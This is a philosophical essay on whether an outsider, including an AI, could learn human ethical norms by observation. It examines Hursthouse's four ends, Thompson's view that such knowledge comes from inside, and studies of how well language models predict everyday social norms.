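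Observation is still useful. Hlobil and Nieswandt think that someone with a sound upbringing can learn more about ethics by studying human nature, such as people's emotional and social needs. In the 1940s, many British hospitals let parents visit a sick child for only an hour or two a week, because the staff thought that visits upset the children. In 1952 James Robertson, a social worker, filmed a two-year-old girl during eight days in hospital and showed how miserable she was without her mother. Over the following years, hospitals began to let parents in. The film could change the minds of doctors and nurses because they already thought that a small child's misery was a reason to change the rules. An outsider with no view about that would have learned from the film only that the rules made her cry.

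## Whether the four ends bind an animal that can question them

Hursthouse thinks that people can question and change any way of living, but that a character trait must still serve the four ends to be a virtue. As Copp and Sobel point out, she says that we no longer accept "the idea that nature could be normative with respect to us", and a few pages later that the ends substantially limit what she can reasonably call a virtue. It isn't obvious how both can be true. Her own example of a trait that the ends might rule out is the kind of impartial benevolence that the philosopher Peter Singer recommends. If the ends do rule it out, an outsider that had studied them would still have learned something about human norms.

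### What Hursthouse doubts

In *On Virtue Ethics*, Hursthouse asks whether a "completely impersonal benevolence", as Singer might conceive it, is a virtue. Her challenge to his supporters is about family and friends. She asks how rational animals that had come to "care naught for their own children or each other's company" could still be social animals that bring up their young. Copp and Sobel describe this benevolence as directed towards members of all species alike, which makes her worry sound like one about animals. Their description has some basis, since Singer thinks that an animal's suffering matters as much as similar suffering in a person.

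Her reply to the philosopher Brad Hooker, *Virtue Ethics vs. Rule-Consequentialism* (2002), also suggests that she does not object in principle to helping other species. She says that compassion may well require vegetarianism, and that courage may require someone to die for an animal or an alien.

Her verdict on impartial benevolence is tentative. She says that its supporters should offer at least a speculation about how people who practised it could go on living together and raising children, and a plausible story would meet this challenge. She doesn't say that impartial benevolence is a vice, or that people who practised it would die out.

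It is also doubtful that Singer recommends the trait she describes. In *Outsiders* (2004) he defends his view that we are as obliged to help a stranger as a neighbour's child. One critic, Raymond Gastil, complained about the "flatness" of Singer's map of obligation. But a mother could accept what Singer says about the neighbour's child and still put her own child first.

Other kinds of impartiality are easier to live with than the one Hursthouse has in mind. In *Partiality and the Virtues*, Cottingham contrasts a strict utilitarianism, which would have us help others before our own children when the others have stronger claims, with indirect versions that let us favour our children if the general practice of doing so is best for everyone. *Overriding Virtue* (2019) suggests a milder view, in which benevolence sometimes overrides or redirects our natural sympathies, because the needy people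 we happen to notice don't deserve help more than those we fail to notice.

Hursthouse's challenge applies to people who care nothing for their own children. Mrs Jellyby in Dickens's *Bleak House* comes close to being such a person, since she devotes herself to a settlement in Africa and neglects her children. The challenge barely applies to a parent who loves her children and gives a tenth of her income to strangers.

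### What an outsider could find out

An outsider could break Hursthouse's challenge into questions about what happens to people who practise complete impartiality. In her reply to Hooker, she makes clear that survival and enjoyment concern the person who has the trait, while the other two ends concern more than that person.

| Question | Evidence that would help | What the evidence would leave open |
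|---|---|---|
| Do the children grow up healthy and able to trust people? | Medical records, and studies that follow children from communes and orphanages into adult life | Whether a healthy child has missed something if nobody ever put her first |
| Do people still make friends? | Whom they visit, whom they turn to when ill, how lonely they say they are | Whether a friend who would leave you for any needier stranger is a friend |
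| Does the community last? | How many of the children stay, what members quarrel about, why communities break up | Whether a community that did much good and then dissolved has failed |
| Do the benefactors live long and enjoy their lives? | Death rates, illness, what they say about their lives | Whether they are right to enjoy what they enjoy |
| What happens to the strangers they help? | Deaths and illnesses that the help prevented | Whether the strangers belong to the group whose good functioning counts |

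Plato had already offered a speculation of the sort Hursthouse wants. In the *Republic*, nurses bring up the rulers' children in common and no parent knows which child is theirs, so that adults will care about all of them. Aristotle replied that people take least care of what they share with the most others, and that affection spread so widely would be weak. They disagreed largely about facts, and later communities have provided some evidence.

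The Oneida Community, a religious commune founded in New York State in 1848, raised its children together and criticised mothers who became too attached to their own. It lasted about thirty years. In many Israeli kibbutzim, children slept in a communal house and spent a few hours a day with their parents, but by the end of the 1990s practically all the kibbutzim had moved the children into their parents' homes. Both cases give Aristotle some support, but neither is a clean test, because Oneida also broke up over its leadership and its rules about sex, and kibbutz parents had never stopped preferring their own children. Both communities also favoured their own members over strangers, so they didn't practise the benevolence that Hursthouse doubts.

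Suppose the outsider somehow obtained better evidence and found that the children of completely impartial parents grew up healthy but trusted few people, that the parents had few close friends, and that each household saved the lives of ten children in other countries. Saving ten children contributes considerably to the continuance of the species. Whether it also contributes to the good functioning of the group depends on whether "the group" means the household, the country or everyone.

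The outsider would also need to know how well a trait must serve the four ends to count as a virtue. According to Copp and Sobel, Hursthouse doubts that impartial benevolence would serve the ends as well as our present norms of benevolence do. By that comparison, a trait could fail just by making childhood slightly worse. But in her reply to Hooker, she says that a virtue must conduce to the ends "or at least not be inimical to" them, which is a much easier standard to meet. The outsider can't tell from the records which standard is right.

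The town's records also can't show how many people to imagine with the trait. Hursthouse imagines a whole species of impartial benefactors. But a town might do very badly if everyone were like Mrs Jellyby and rather well if one person in fifty were, much as a wolf pack does well although most of its members don't breed. A defender of Hursthouse can reply that a virtue has to be good in anyone who has it. That may be true, but it is a claim about virtue that the outsider couldn't find in the records.

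Now suppose that the results were much worse, and every community of impartial benefactors broke up within a generation, leaving neglected children behind and helping nobody for long. Complete impartiality would then fail by any of these standards. The outsider would know this as surely as a naturalist knows that a lame wolf can't hunt, but it might still not know that complete impartiality isn't a virtue.

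### Copp and Sobel's dilemma

Copp and Sobel ask what follows if impartial benevolence doesn't serve the four ends. If people then have no good moral reason to adopt it, nature does help determine how they should live, which Hursthouse seemed to deny. If impartial benevolence could still be good, the ends don't decide which traits are virtues, and she has given up the naturalism she took from Foot.

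Copp and Sobel also think her list needs a new defence once she applies it to people. She arrived at it by generalising about plants and animals, and she thinks nature determines how those should live. Because she says people are different, she has to explain why the same ends should count for them. Copp and Sobel find no such explanation. Without one, they say, she can only advise people to do what they can rightly see themselves as having reason to do, and this "is not a theory".

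Hursthouse can escape the contradiction. She denied that nature is normative for people because they live in too many ways for us to learn how they should live from how they do live, but nature could still rule some ways out. The properties of steel similarly rule out many bridges without determining which one an engineer should build. John Hare recommends a position like this after posing a similar dilemma for Hursthouse. He thinks the four ends constrain our ideals of a good life but don't provide them, as Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 4.4.3, “The Good Promise-Keeper”* explains. This position still needs a reason why an ideal must respect the constraint. An engineer respects the properties of steel because otherwise the bridge will fall down, but it isn't clear what the corresponding reason would be for someone who can question survival, reproduction and the other ends.

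Copp and Sobel imagine a nonhuman creature as rational and as nice as we are, and suppose that human life would go better if we exploited it. They think Hursthouse's list of ends would apparently require her to call us morally defective for not exploiting it fully. This seems unfair to her, since she had already told Hooker that a virtue need only avoid harming the ends, and leaving the creature alone would usually do them no harm. But suppose human beings will die out unless they exploit the creature. Leaving it alone would then harm one of the ends, the continuance of the species, and it is still far from obvious that people who refused to exploit it would be bad human beings.

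### Limits set by stubborn material

The philosopher Julia Annas has suggested that Hursthouse treats the ends as a biological barrier. As Settegast explains this reading, practical reason has to work with human nature and can't shape it as it likes. People can decide who looks after babies, but babies will need looking after whatever they decide. If parents are unable to care about all children equally, a morality that requires them to do so won't work.

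This reading fits Hursthouse's argument, since she asks how impartial benevolence could survive from one generation to the next. It also has some popular appeal. Kirkham (2013) observes that many people think nature, or perhaps human nature, limits the ends we should pursue, and have used this idea to respond to new technologies.

But a limit on what people can do isn't a reason against wanting to do it. Annas raises a similar objection herself. According to Settegast, it shows that if the ends were only a barrier, they would restrict reason from outside without making anyone's reasons better or worse. A man with a broken leg can't run to a drowning child, but the child's danger is still just as good a reason to run. If people can't love strangers as they love their own children, that may just be unfortunate.

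Limits can also change. Before safe formula milk existed, a newborn needed a woman who could nurse it. A father can now feed the baby from a bottle, and he isn't breaking a norm that used to apply to him. People can sometimes get around stubborn feelings similarly. Someone whose sympathy hardly extends beyond her own street can set up a monthly bank transfer to a charity abroad that will keep helping strangers whatever she feels about them. *Overriding Virtue* argues that our evolved feelings aren't above reproach, so a stubborn feeling may still be one we should override.

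If Annas's reading is right, an outsider that had established the facts about the ends would know which moralities people could live by and what they would have to sacrifice for each. It could warn the founders of a commune, for example, that parents will probably want their children back. But if the founders then asked whether they should train the next generation not to want this, the outsider could not answer from the facts about human limits.

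### Ends that belong to ethical thought

Settegast connects the ends more closely with reasons. A woman who has promised to help a friend move house gets up early because she promised, without thinking about the good functioning of her social group. On Settegast's reading of Hursthouse, acting on good reasons by its nature contributes to the four ends, even though people don't usually aim at them, and that contribution is part of what makes the reasons good. Christoph Halbig objects that people don't necessarily pursue these ends, but on this reading that doesn't matter.

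To explain why the ends have this role, Settegast compares them with Ludwig Wittgenstein's hinge propositions, which people take for granted when they doubt or check anything else. A detective who wants to know where a suspect was last Tuesday doesn't first check that the world existed last Tuesday. Similarly, people who argue about what to do would be taking the four ends for granted, and their arguments would make no sense otherwise. The ends would then bind practical reason because they belong to its form, whereas Annas's barrier only obstructs it. Settegast calls the account's aims exegetical rather than critical, so it mainly defends a reading of Hursthouse and leaves room to doubt that she is right.

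Supporters of impartial benevolence do argue much as this account predicts. They say that malaria kills children and makes them suffer, which is an appeal to survival and freedom from pain. But if both sides in the dispute already accept these ends, the ends can't settle it. A mother can't work out from them whether her daughter's survival should matter more to her than the survival of a stranger's daughter.

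In a related objection, which Settegast discusses, Christopher Gowans argued that simply applying the four ends as a test wouldn't give us anything resembling our morality, and in particular that we couldn't derive moral universalism from them. Settegast answers that Hursthouse never meant people to apply the ends directly to their ethical beliefs as a test. This reply protects her from his objection but weakens her case against impartial benevolence, where she seems to apply the ends fairly directly.

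The continuance of the species is also a poor hinge. The South African philosopher David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm and that people should stop having children. Most readers disagree, but they understand the conclusion and can offer reasons against it, whereas they wouldn't know how to argue with a detective who doubted that there had been a last Tuesday. Freedom from pain is a more convincing hinge. If a man admitted that his plan would leave everyone in agony but couldn't see why this counted against it, we would wonder whether he was discussing what to do at all.

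An outsider could learn a lot about which ends people treat as fixed by listening to them argue. It might notice that "the children would starve" usually ends a discussion and that "the neighbours would laugh" usually doesn't. It would then understand what people's moral arguments are about, which is more than it could learn by watching what they do. But Settegast holds that people commit themselves to the ends by reasoning about how to act. An outsider that only recorded their arguments would know that people treat the ends as fixed, but not whether they should. Even if it joined in the reasoning, it would still have to decide between the mother's daughter and the stranger's.

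### Why be a good human being?

Micah Lott addresses the authority of human nature more directly in *Why Be a Good Human Being?* (2014). Even if moral norms are natural norms for human beings, a rational person can step back from human nature, as McDowell's wolf steps back from the habits of wolves, and ask why she should care about being a good specimen of her kind.

Copp and Sobel point out that a morally serious person might ask this too, not just the immoralist people usually imagine. She might, for example, give most of her income to strangers. She is a rational agent, a sentient being and a mammal as well as a human being, and she wonders why her obligations should depend on her species.

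Settegast takes part of an answer from John Lemos, who argues that a wider kind usually takes its standard from a narrower one. A chair is good furniture only if it is a good chair, and a lion is a good mammal only if it is a good lion. Hursthouse adds that the idea of a person as merely a self-conscious being contains too little to generate the standards by which we judge people. Lemos's argument seems right about mammals, but the woman who gives away her income could reply that a stranger's pain matters because it is pain, and that she needs no richer standard to know she should relieve it.

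Lott thinks the best response to someone who asks why she should be a good human being appeals to practical reason. Being a good human being largely means recognising good reasons and acting on them. She is therefore asking for a reason to act on good reasons, and her asking shows that she already thinks reasons count. The response works, but Lott sees that it raises a problem for naturalism. If good reasons have authority just because they are good reasons, it is no longer clear what the human species has to do with it, and moral goodness may not be a kind of natural goodness. Lott thinks naturalists may be able to answer the question without giving up their naturalism, but that doing so is harder than some of them have supposed.

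One possible answer is that human nature affects which reasons people have, but the authority comes from the reasons. A green turtle buries her eggs on a beach and swims away, and the hatchlings find the sea without her. If turtles could reason, a mother turtle might have no reason to stay. A human baby would die if its parents left it on a beach, so they have a reason to stay. The difference comes from facts about the two species, but the parents don't have to think that they should stay because humans characteristically do.

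An outsider would gain more from its facts on this view than on the others. If it knew that a child's helplessness gives the parents a reason to look after the child, it could learn many further norms by studying how long children need care and whether passing from one adult to another harms them. A doctor who already cares about her patients learns what she should do from drug trials in much the same way. But studying children would not teach the outsider that their helplessness is a reason, just as drug trials don't teach the doctor to care about her patients.

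Suppose the outsider discovers that children do badly unless some adult puts them first. Hursthouse could use this finding against complete impartiality. An indirect utilitarian could accept it too, and conclude that parents should put their own children first because children everywhere will then do better. The two might raise their families in the same way and agree about every fact concerning the four ends. But one mother sits up with her sick daughter because it is her daughter, while the utilitarian mother would add, if asked, that the world goes better when mothers do this. Bernard Williams said that a man who needs a principle to justify saving his own wife has "one thought too many". Many people would say the same of the utilitarian mother, and further facts about survival, reproduction, enjoyment or the group would not show whether they were right.

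## Whether the human standard has to be known from inside

Few people who take sides between the two mothers have studied how either kind of upbringing turns out. They judge as people who have been somebody's child, and some of them have sat up with a sick child of their own. Thompson thinks we likewise have our most basic knowledge of how people should live because we live human lives, not because we study them.

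This objection differs from McDowell's, which used a reasoning wolf to argue that a description of a species can't determine what a reasoning animal should do. Thompson thinks a true description of the human way of living does set the standard for people. But if he is right about how we know that description, an outsider may be unable to learn the part that matters to ethics.

### Thompson's three claims

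In an appendix to *The Representation of Life*, Thompson divides Foot's theory into three claims. The most abstract is that practical reason could belong to a life form as wings belong to doves, and could differ from one life form to another. He imagines creatures that reason only about how to satisfy their appetites, and never do something simply because they promised to. Foot can allow that such creatures are possible, and has to deny only that every reasoning animal must be like them.

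He next claims that human beings are not like them. People call one another's choices bad, and advise against them, without first studying what the other person wants. A woman who finds her brother reading their sister's diary tells him to stop and doesn't ask what he hopes to gain.

The last claim is that a person who reasons well will act on considerations of justice, benevolence and prudence, among others. Callicles, a character in Plato's *Gorgias* who thinks the weak invented conventional justice to hold down the strong, could accept all the earlier claims. He agrees that human beings have a natural way to live, but has a different idea of what it is.

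An outsider could assess much of this. Thompson says the claim about possible kinds of practical reason is a matter of logic, which even a very alien intelligence could accept. An outsider could also observe the quarrel over the diary, though a sceptic might say that people who talk this way are all mistaken. But Thompson denies that anyone learns the truth of the claim about justice by studying how people live. He says we have to know it "from inside", and that at some level our confidence in it must be "groundless".

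### Knowing one's own kind without looking

Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, begins with a case in which a biologist learns both the facts about a species and the standard for judging its members by observation. On a distant reef, she finds a tiny jellyfish with very short tentacles and takes it for a deformed specimen of a species she knows, perhaps damaged by pollution. She then finds many more like it, both there and on another reef many miles away, and realises that she has found a new species, which she names the umbrella jelly. Her first specimen was sound after all. In time she can say that the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles and that a particular animal has lost one. Thompson says that doctors and dentists learn about human beings in the same way.

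Many of Foot's critics assume that all knowledge of a species comes from observation, so that her theory would turn ethics into a branch of biology. Thompson replies with examples of what people know about themselves without observation. A man who gets up from the kitchen table to put his camera away upstairs knows what he is doing before there is much for anyone to see. People also know in this way that they are hungry.

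Thompson then moves from the individual to the species. An animal can be hungry only if hunger has a place in the life of its kind, so hunger isn't a personal peculiarity like a scar. Similarly, someone who has never learned a method of calculation can't be doing long division, whatever he writes down. So a person who knows that she is hungry can work out, without studying anybody, that she belongs to a kind of living thing that gets hungry. The same reasoning applies to pain, thought and deliberate action. Thompson suggests that ethical knowledge might be another kind of knowledge we have of our own life form from within.

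This argument proves much less than the appendix asserts, and Thompson himself describes the opening it makes as narrow. It starts from "I am hungry" and establishes only that human beings have a certain capacity. Similar reasoning about promises would show that human beings can treat a promise as a reason, which Callicles never denied, but not that they are right to do so.

Thompson also argues that each of us can think of the human life form as "the life form I bear", much as we each think of ourselves as "I", and that the concept *human* therefore does not depend on observation. Ordóñez Angulo (2021), in *Knowledge from experience*, argues that the concept does depend on experience and that Thompson's argument is unsound, a criticism that also appears in *When is a concept a priori?* (2024). This dispute matters little to whether an outsider could learn human norms. A woman who wakes in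 a dark room with no memory can think "I" without knowing her name or age. She can also think "my life form", but she can't learn from that thought how many teeth people have or whether they should keep their promises.

### Repairing a ship at sea

As Settegast explains, Hursthouse thinks we can test our beliefs about virtue only from within the ethical outlook we acquired growing up. She borrows an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath. Sailors far from land can't rebuild their ship from scratch, but they can replace a rotten plank while standing on the others. After enough repairs, none of the original planks may be left. Similarly, people can give up one ethical belief because it doesn't fit the rest, and later give up some of the rest.

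The image is meant to answer the worry that people who judge their upbringing by the values it gave them will only confirm their prejudices. It also leaves room for an outsider to contribute, because an ethical outlook includes beliefs about how life goes. Hursthouse gives the example that lying doesn't benefit the liar, since other people eventually find out. She denies that statistics could establish such beliefs. But if an outsider's records showed that nine in ten liars were never caught, an honest person should surely rely on other reasons for honesty instead, such as a friend's need to trust her.

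Atheist Ethicist's blog post *The Neurathian Procedure for Moral Justification* (2018) asks why we should build one boat, or body of beliefs, for science and another for ethics. If there is only one, an outsider that knew a lot of science would already have part of it. That seems a fair point about the liars, but it helps less when two moral beliefs conflict with each other.

Suppose people in a town believe that adults must keep any bargain they freely make, and also that nobody may own a slave. Then a man deep in debt freely agrees to become his neighbour's slave for life. Any careful outsider with a record of the town's beliefs could see that one of these two beliefs has to change. The townspeople would probably decide that some bargains don't bind. The outsider could make the beliefs consistent just as easily by allowing this kind of slavery. The outsider could ask which belief the townspeople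 held more firmly, but that wouldn't show which belief was right, because slave owners have held their beliefs firmly too.

Jordan (2016), in *Ethical Naturalism and the Justification of Claims about Human Form*, thinks that Foot's defenders have a weak position if they rest it on groundless norms. Jordan proposes that people can justify their confidence in these norms by how well their beliefs fit together. This would help an outsider somewhat, because it can only record a groundless conviction but can examine how one belief supports another. The town's two ways of becoming consistent show why the outsider might still choose badly.

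The crew in Neurath's image need not have been born on board. Adults emigrate, convert or join religious orders, and come to see reasons that they didn't see before. But they arrive with ethical beliefs of their own and can start revising from those, whereas an inquirer with no ethical beliefs would have nothing to start from.

### When practice helps to make a norm true

One of Thompson's remarks surprisingly helps the outsider. He says that people's general tendency to treat justice as a source of reasons is part of what makes human beings the kind of animal they are. He concludes that our use of such thoughts is "part of what makes these thoughts true". So an outsider that notes how people give "I promised" as a reason, and expect others to accept it, may have recorded part of what makes promises binding, as well as people's opinions about them.

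Rules of etiquette are valid almost entirely because people follow them. If people in a country take off their shoes at the door, it is rude there to keep them on, and a visitor who has watched enough people come home knows the rule as well as anyone. An outsider could learn justice the same way if justice were like etiquette, but Thompson introduces Foot's theory partly to explain why justice has an authority that etiquette lacks. The more the norms of justice depend on human practice alone for their validity, the easier they are for an outsider to learn, but the more they resemble etiquette.

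Thompson requires the practice to be characteristic of human beings, but a characteristic practice can be rare, as breeding is among mayflies. He uses this point to answer cynics who cite the bloodshed in human history as proof that justice isn't natural to us. The answer is good, but it also means the outsider can't prove that justice is natural by counting how many people are just.

### Telling sound practice from defective practice

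Callicles could accept every entry in the outsider's record. He knows that Athenians praise justice and feel ashamed of injustice, but he thinks they do so because their elders caught them young and tamed them like lion cubs. On this view, the just person would be what Thompson calls a human bonsai, so the dispute is about which kinds of upbringing damage people.

Observers can sometimes tell whether a way of treating another species deforms its members' lives. Thompson supposes that people deform the lives of chimpanzees when they keep them in zoos and teach them bits of sign language, and he compares this with the binding of Chinese women's feet. A doctor from anywhere could see the harm by comparing bound feet with unbound ones and watching the women try to walk. Nobody can make a similar comparison to judge the effect of a moral upbringing on the mind, because a child whom nobody brings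 up is damaged in other ways. Thompson says we can judge upbringings only by applying our basic judgments about what counts as a reason, and these judgments come from our own upbringing and reflection.

People mark many of their own actions as failures, which gives the outsider evidence of their norms. Thompson compares the naturalist to a linguist. A linguist who isn't a native speaker learns to recognise slips partly because speakers correct themselves and each other. An outsider could use apologies in the same way. A man who apologises for forgetting to repay a loan shows that he regards this as a failure. An outsider that collected apologies, excuses and offers of compensation could learn to recognise most everyday wrongs, including many it had never seen before.

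This method fails when people correct one another wrongly. If everyone who speaks a dialect drops a certain consonant, dropping it is correct in that dialect. But a girl with bound feet might well have apologised when her mother scolded her for loosening the bandages, and an outsider that relied on apologies would have wrongly concluded that the girl was at fault.

*Cosmic Outlooks and Neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics* argues that even Hursthouse doesn't explore the inside standpoint deeply enough. McPherson thinks that human nature contains both good and bad, and that to sort it we need "strong evaluation", meaning judgments about what is noblest and best in us. An outsider's list of human tendencies would need sorting. But judging from inside doesn't guarantee judging well, since Callicles also had firm views about what was noblest in human beings, and he thought it was the strength to take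 more than one's share.

### Two routes to the same fact

People can often know the same fact in different ways. Someone standing in the hall can see that a man is carrying his camera up the stairs, which the man himself knows without observation. Thompson also allows that a Martian with a telescope could discover that human beings think. He says that in such cases there are "two forms of knowledge, but not two things known". He doesn't say whether this is also true of justice, but his argument gives no reason to think it isn't. He set out to show that people can know things about their own kind without observation, and others might still learn the same things by observing.

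An observer would usually know less than the person acting, and know it later. A man leaving the table knows where he is going, but a woman watching from the hall has to wait until he reaches the stairs to find out. If he absent-mindedly put a camera in the fridge, she would have to know his plan to be sure it was a mistake. She could ask him whether he had done what he meant to do, but she would need some judgment of her own to say whether it was worth doing.

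Another of Thompson's examples helps to show what this judgment depends on. He describes creatures exactly like us that evolved independently on another planet, and says they would belong to a different life form because their history is different. Suppose a woman from that planet moves to Leeds. Strictly speaking, she is an outsider. But her parents, who were just like human parents, taught her to keep her promises and leave other people's diaries alone, and she would soon find out how similar her new neighbours were. It would be absurd to say she couldn't know as well as they do that her landlord shouldn't read her letters.

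Callicles is human but, if Foot is right, badly wrong about justice, whereas the woman in Leeds gets it right without being human. So an outsider seems to need sound practical judgment rather than membership in the species. The woman got that judgment from her upbringing, and an inquirer without such an upbringing would have to get it some other way.

Thompson might resist this, since he says we have no more insight into what would be a reason for Martians than into what would be good eyesight for them. That is true now, when nobody has met a Martian. But a biologist who lived among Martians for a few years could learn a lot about their eyesight by finding out what they needed to see. If reasons were similar, she could learn about those too, though she would first need some idea of which Martians were living well.

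### Starting from one's own life

One might doubt that an AI could learn even as much as the biologist on the reef. Human naturalists have bodies and have been hungry, and perhaps they understand other creatures by starting from their own lives. The Nature Institute, which warns against projecting human experience onto other organisms, makes a similar point that we too are organisms, so our experience must belong somewhere in biology.

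In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that only living things can know life. He imagined a perfect mathematical mind with no body looking at an organism. Matter passes through the organism all the time as it feeds and excretes, so the mind would see a pattern moving through particles, like a wave in water. Jonas thought the mind would miss that something was keeping itself alive.

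Thompson raises a more radical doubt, because he counts thought itself as a phenomenon of life. If that means nothing lifeless can think, an AI could know nothing at all. But this doubt isn't specific to human norms, since the AI would be as ignorant of mildew on an oak as of injustice in a person.

The oak is a good test of the idea that naturalists start from their own lives, because people share so little with it. An oak has no mouth, feels no hunger, and makes most of its substance out of air and water. Starting from human life misled people about plants for a very long time. Aristotle compared a plant's roots to a mouth and thought that plants took their food from the earth. In the seventeenth century, the Flemish chemist Jan Baptist van Helmont planted a five-pound willow in 200 pounds of dried soil and gave it only water. Five years later the tree weighed about 169 pounds, and the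 soil had lost only a couple of ounces. He concluded, wrongly, that the tree was made of water. Later experiments with gases and light showed how much of a plant comes from the air. The investigators needed scales and sealed jars, but they didn't need to have felt hunger themselves.

A defender of Jonas could reply that van Helmont wouldn't have wondered what fed the tree if he had never eaten. Eating may well have led him to the question. Moosavi's point about volcanoes also gives the reply some force, since an observer has to assume that an organism has a good before saying what any part is for, and being hungry is an obvious way to learn that food is good for living things. But it may not be the only way. People born unable to feel pain can learn from parents and doctors which injuries are dangerous, and one of them could presumably become a competent vet. She would still know what it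 is to be tired or hungry, so her case suggests that an inquirer can do without much of the experience of living, but doesn't prove that one could do without all of it.

Thompson's account of where the idea of a life form comes from also counts against Jonas. He points out that we make the same few kinds of judgment about jellyfish, ferns, slime moulds, turnips and people, although these have almost nothing in common. He concludes that we don't extract the idea from examples, and that it is more like the logical ideas of a relation or a process. If so, anything that could reason about relations and processes should be able to use it, whether or not it had ever been alive.

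An outsider that was not alive could therefore probably learn what a sound oak is. A botanist doesn't have to take an oak's point of view, because oaks have no views about how they should live. People do, and they act on them. When a woman says she can't leave the hospital because she promised her father she would stay, an inquirer that had never been tired could still learn from her pulse and sleep how the night was harming her. It would also have to understand why she thought the promise justified that harm, and judge whether she was right.

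## What an AI observer has that a field naturalist lacks

An inquirer that doesn't understand why the woman stays at the hospital can ask her. Mech, who watched wolves from a metre away, could not ask them. Once she says that she promised, the inquirer can ask whether she would stay if her father told her to go home, and whether her brother, who promised nothing, may leave. Her answers help separate the promise from other possible reasons for staying, such as fear of what her aunts will say. Lin and colleagues had to take other bees off the comb to separate the possible causes of a bee's behaviour.

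An AI can put such questions to a great many people. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. An AI can also read what people have written over thousands of years, including sermons, advice columns, letters of apology and judges' explanations of their decisions.

### What correction shows that frequency does not

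People in England apologise for interrupting one another, even though they interrupt all day. Hardly any of them have soup for breakfast, but those who do don't have to apologise for it. An observer who judged only by frequency would wrongly conclude that having soup for breakfast was the worse offence.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) defines a behaviour as normative when a large group of people who don't know one another have an established pattern of encouraging it or discouraging the alternative. It treats a regularity that people keep up for other reasons as only a convention. For example, factories cut screw threads to a common size because otherwise the parts won't fit.

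An observer could apply much of this definition without understanding a word, since it could see frowns and hear raised voices. But people let many wrongs pass. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, asked 871 Americans about 450 everyday offences taken from Reddit, such as wearing a friend's underwear. Respondents expected anger, contempt and disgust more often from strangers than from the offender's family and close friends. But they expected strangers to do nothing in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for family and close friends. Someone who counted reprimands on a bus would therefore underestimate how much the passengers minded, and could find out more by asking one of them afterwards.

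The respondents also expected people to gossip about offenders but said that people shouldn't. So punishment has norms of its own, and an observer who recorded only how people punish one another would miss them. Regret can reveal a norm even when nobody was punished. A man who cheated his brother forty years ago and got away with it may still write about it with shame.

People can mislead an observer about their reasons, which a wolf can't do. In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. Shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right but said they chose it for its quality. When the psychologists asked about position, nearly all denied that it had mattered. An AI would have to check what people say against what they do, as a good biographer does.

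People also leave a lot unsaid. Someone who asks for a cup from a table of clean and dirty ones doesn't add that she wants a clean one. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab et al., 2026) tested whether language models can use unstated norms like this one to work out which object a speaker means. Even the strongest models had trouble doing it consistently. A naturalist who watched a kitchen for a week might do better at this than an AI that had read every cookbook.

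### Convictions that people later gave up

Hursthouse points out that people have firmly held beliefs about human nature that turned out to be racist or sexist. Close observation and conversation may not prevent such mistakes. Aristotle was among the best naturalists of the ancient world and could have talked to slaves any day, yet he held that some people are slaves by nature. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, explain that the "neo" in "neo-Aristotelian" signals a resolve to correct his biases about women, children and slaves.

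Criticism is poor evidence of norms where the people with the most to criticise can't speak freely. Hardly any writing by slaves survives from ancient Athens. An AI that read everything we have from the city would find masters complaining about their slaves but almost no slaves complaining about their masters.

Some of these old beliefs included factual claims that an outsider could test. Mary Wollstonecraft argued in 1792 that women seemed frivolous because of their education. In 1873 the Boston doctor Edward Clarke warned that hard study at college damaged women's health. American women graduates surveyed 705 fellow graduates and reported in 1885 that the graduates' health was no worse than other women's. An outsider with no moral education could have carried out that survey and refuted Clarke.

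An AI observer could not have learned from the survey whether women should go to college. Even if study had tired women more than men, they might still have had good reason to study, just as men who ruined their eyesight reading did. Seeing this requires believing that a woman's wish to learn matters as much as a man's, and many of Clarke's readers didn't believe that.

The outsider also cannot simply trust the most recent correction. After the American Civil War, black men in the South gained the vote, and from 1890 one Southern state after another took it away from most of them. Many white Southerners described this as correcting a mistake. An AI reading their newspapers in 1905 would have found a recent conviction, firmly held and supported with reasons, and would have had to judge that those reasons were bad.

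### How well language models predict people's verdicts

Researchers have mostly measured language models' knowledge of human norms by asking the models to predict what people would say. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approach to the ETHICS benchmark of 2020, which tested whether models could predict people's responses to moral dilemmas. A later system, Delphi, was trained on 1.75 million human moral judgments, most of them from educated crowd workers in the United States.

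In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 of these scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked language models to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

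OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came closer to the average than any of the 555 people, with a mean error of 0.68 points. The people had to answer in whole numbers. When the team rounded GPT-4.5's estimates to whole numbers too, the model still beat 553 of the people. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each beat at least 96 per cent.

The comparison favoured the models because they were predicting the average, while the people were giving their own opinions. A woman who likes dogs on buses will miss the average even if she knows that other passengers don't like them. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who judge appropriateness are largely reporting what they think the shared standard is, which seems right for job interviews. They still agree that a fairer test would give people and models the same task.

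Americans gave reading in church an average rating of 6.4, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and prayers, while the models assumed a person reading alone during the service. All four models overrated kissing at the movies, perhaps because books and films show so much of it. They may have learned about cinemas from fiction, much as Schenkel turned to Jack London for a picture of wild wolves. The models tended to overrate the same scenarios, so consulting several of them would not remove the error.

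Models do much worse at estimating how norms differ between societies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) compared four models with 25,422 people in 90 societies who had rated 150 scenarios of the same kind. The people were mostly students, not a representative sample. Within a society, the models' estimates still followed the ratings closely, with average correlations between 0.83 and 0.87. But the models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did best on kissing and flirting, possibly because people write about those more, and worst on ordinary acts such as talking.

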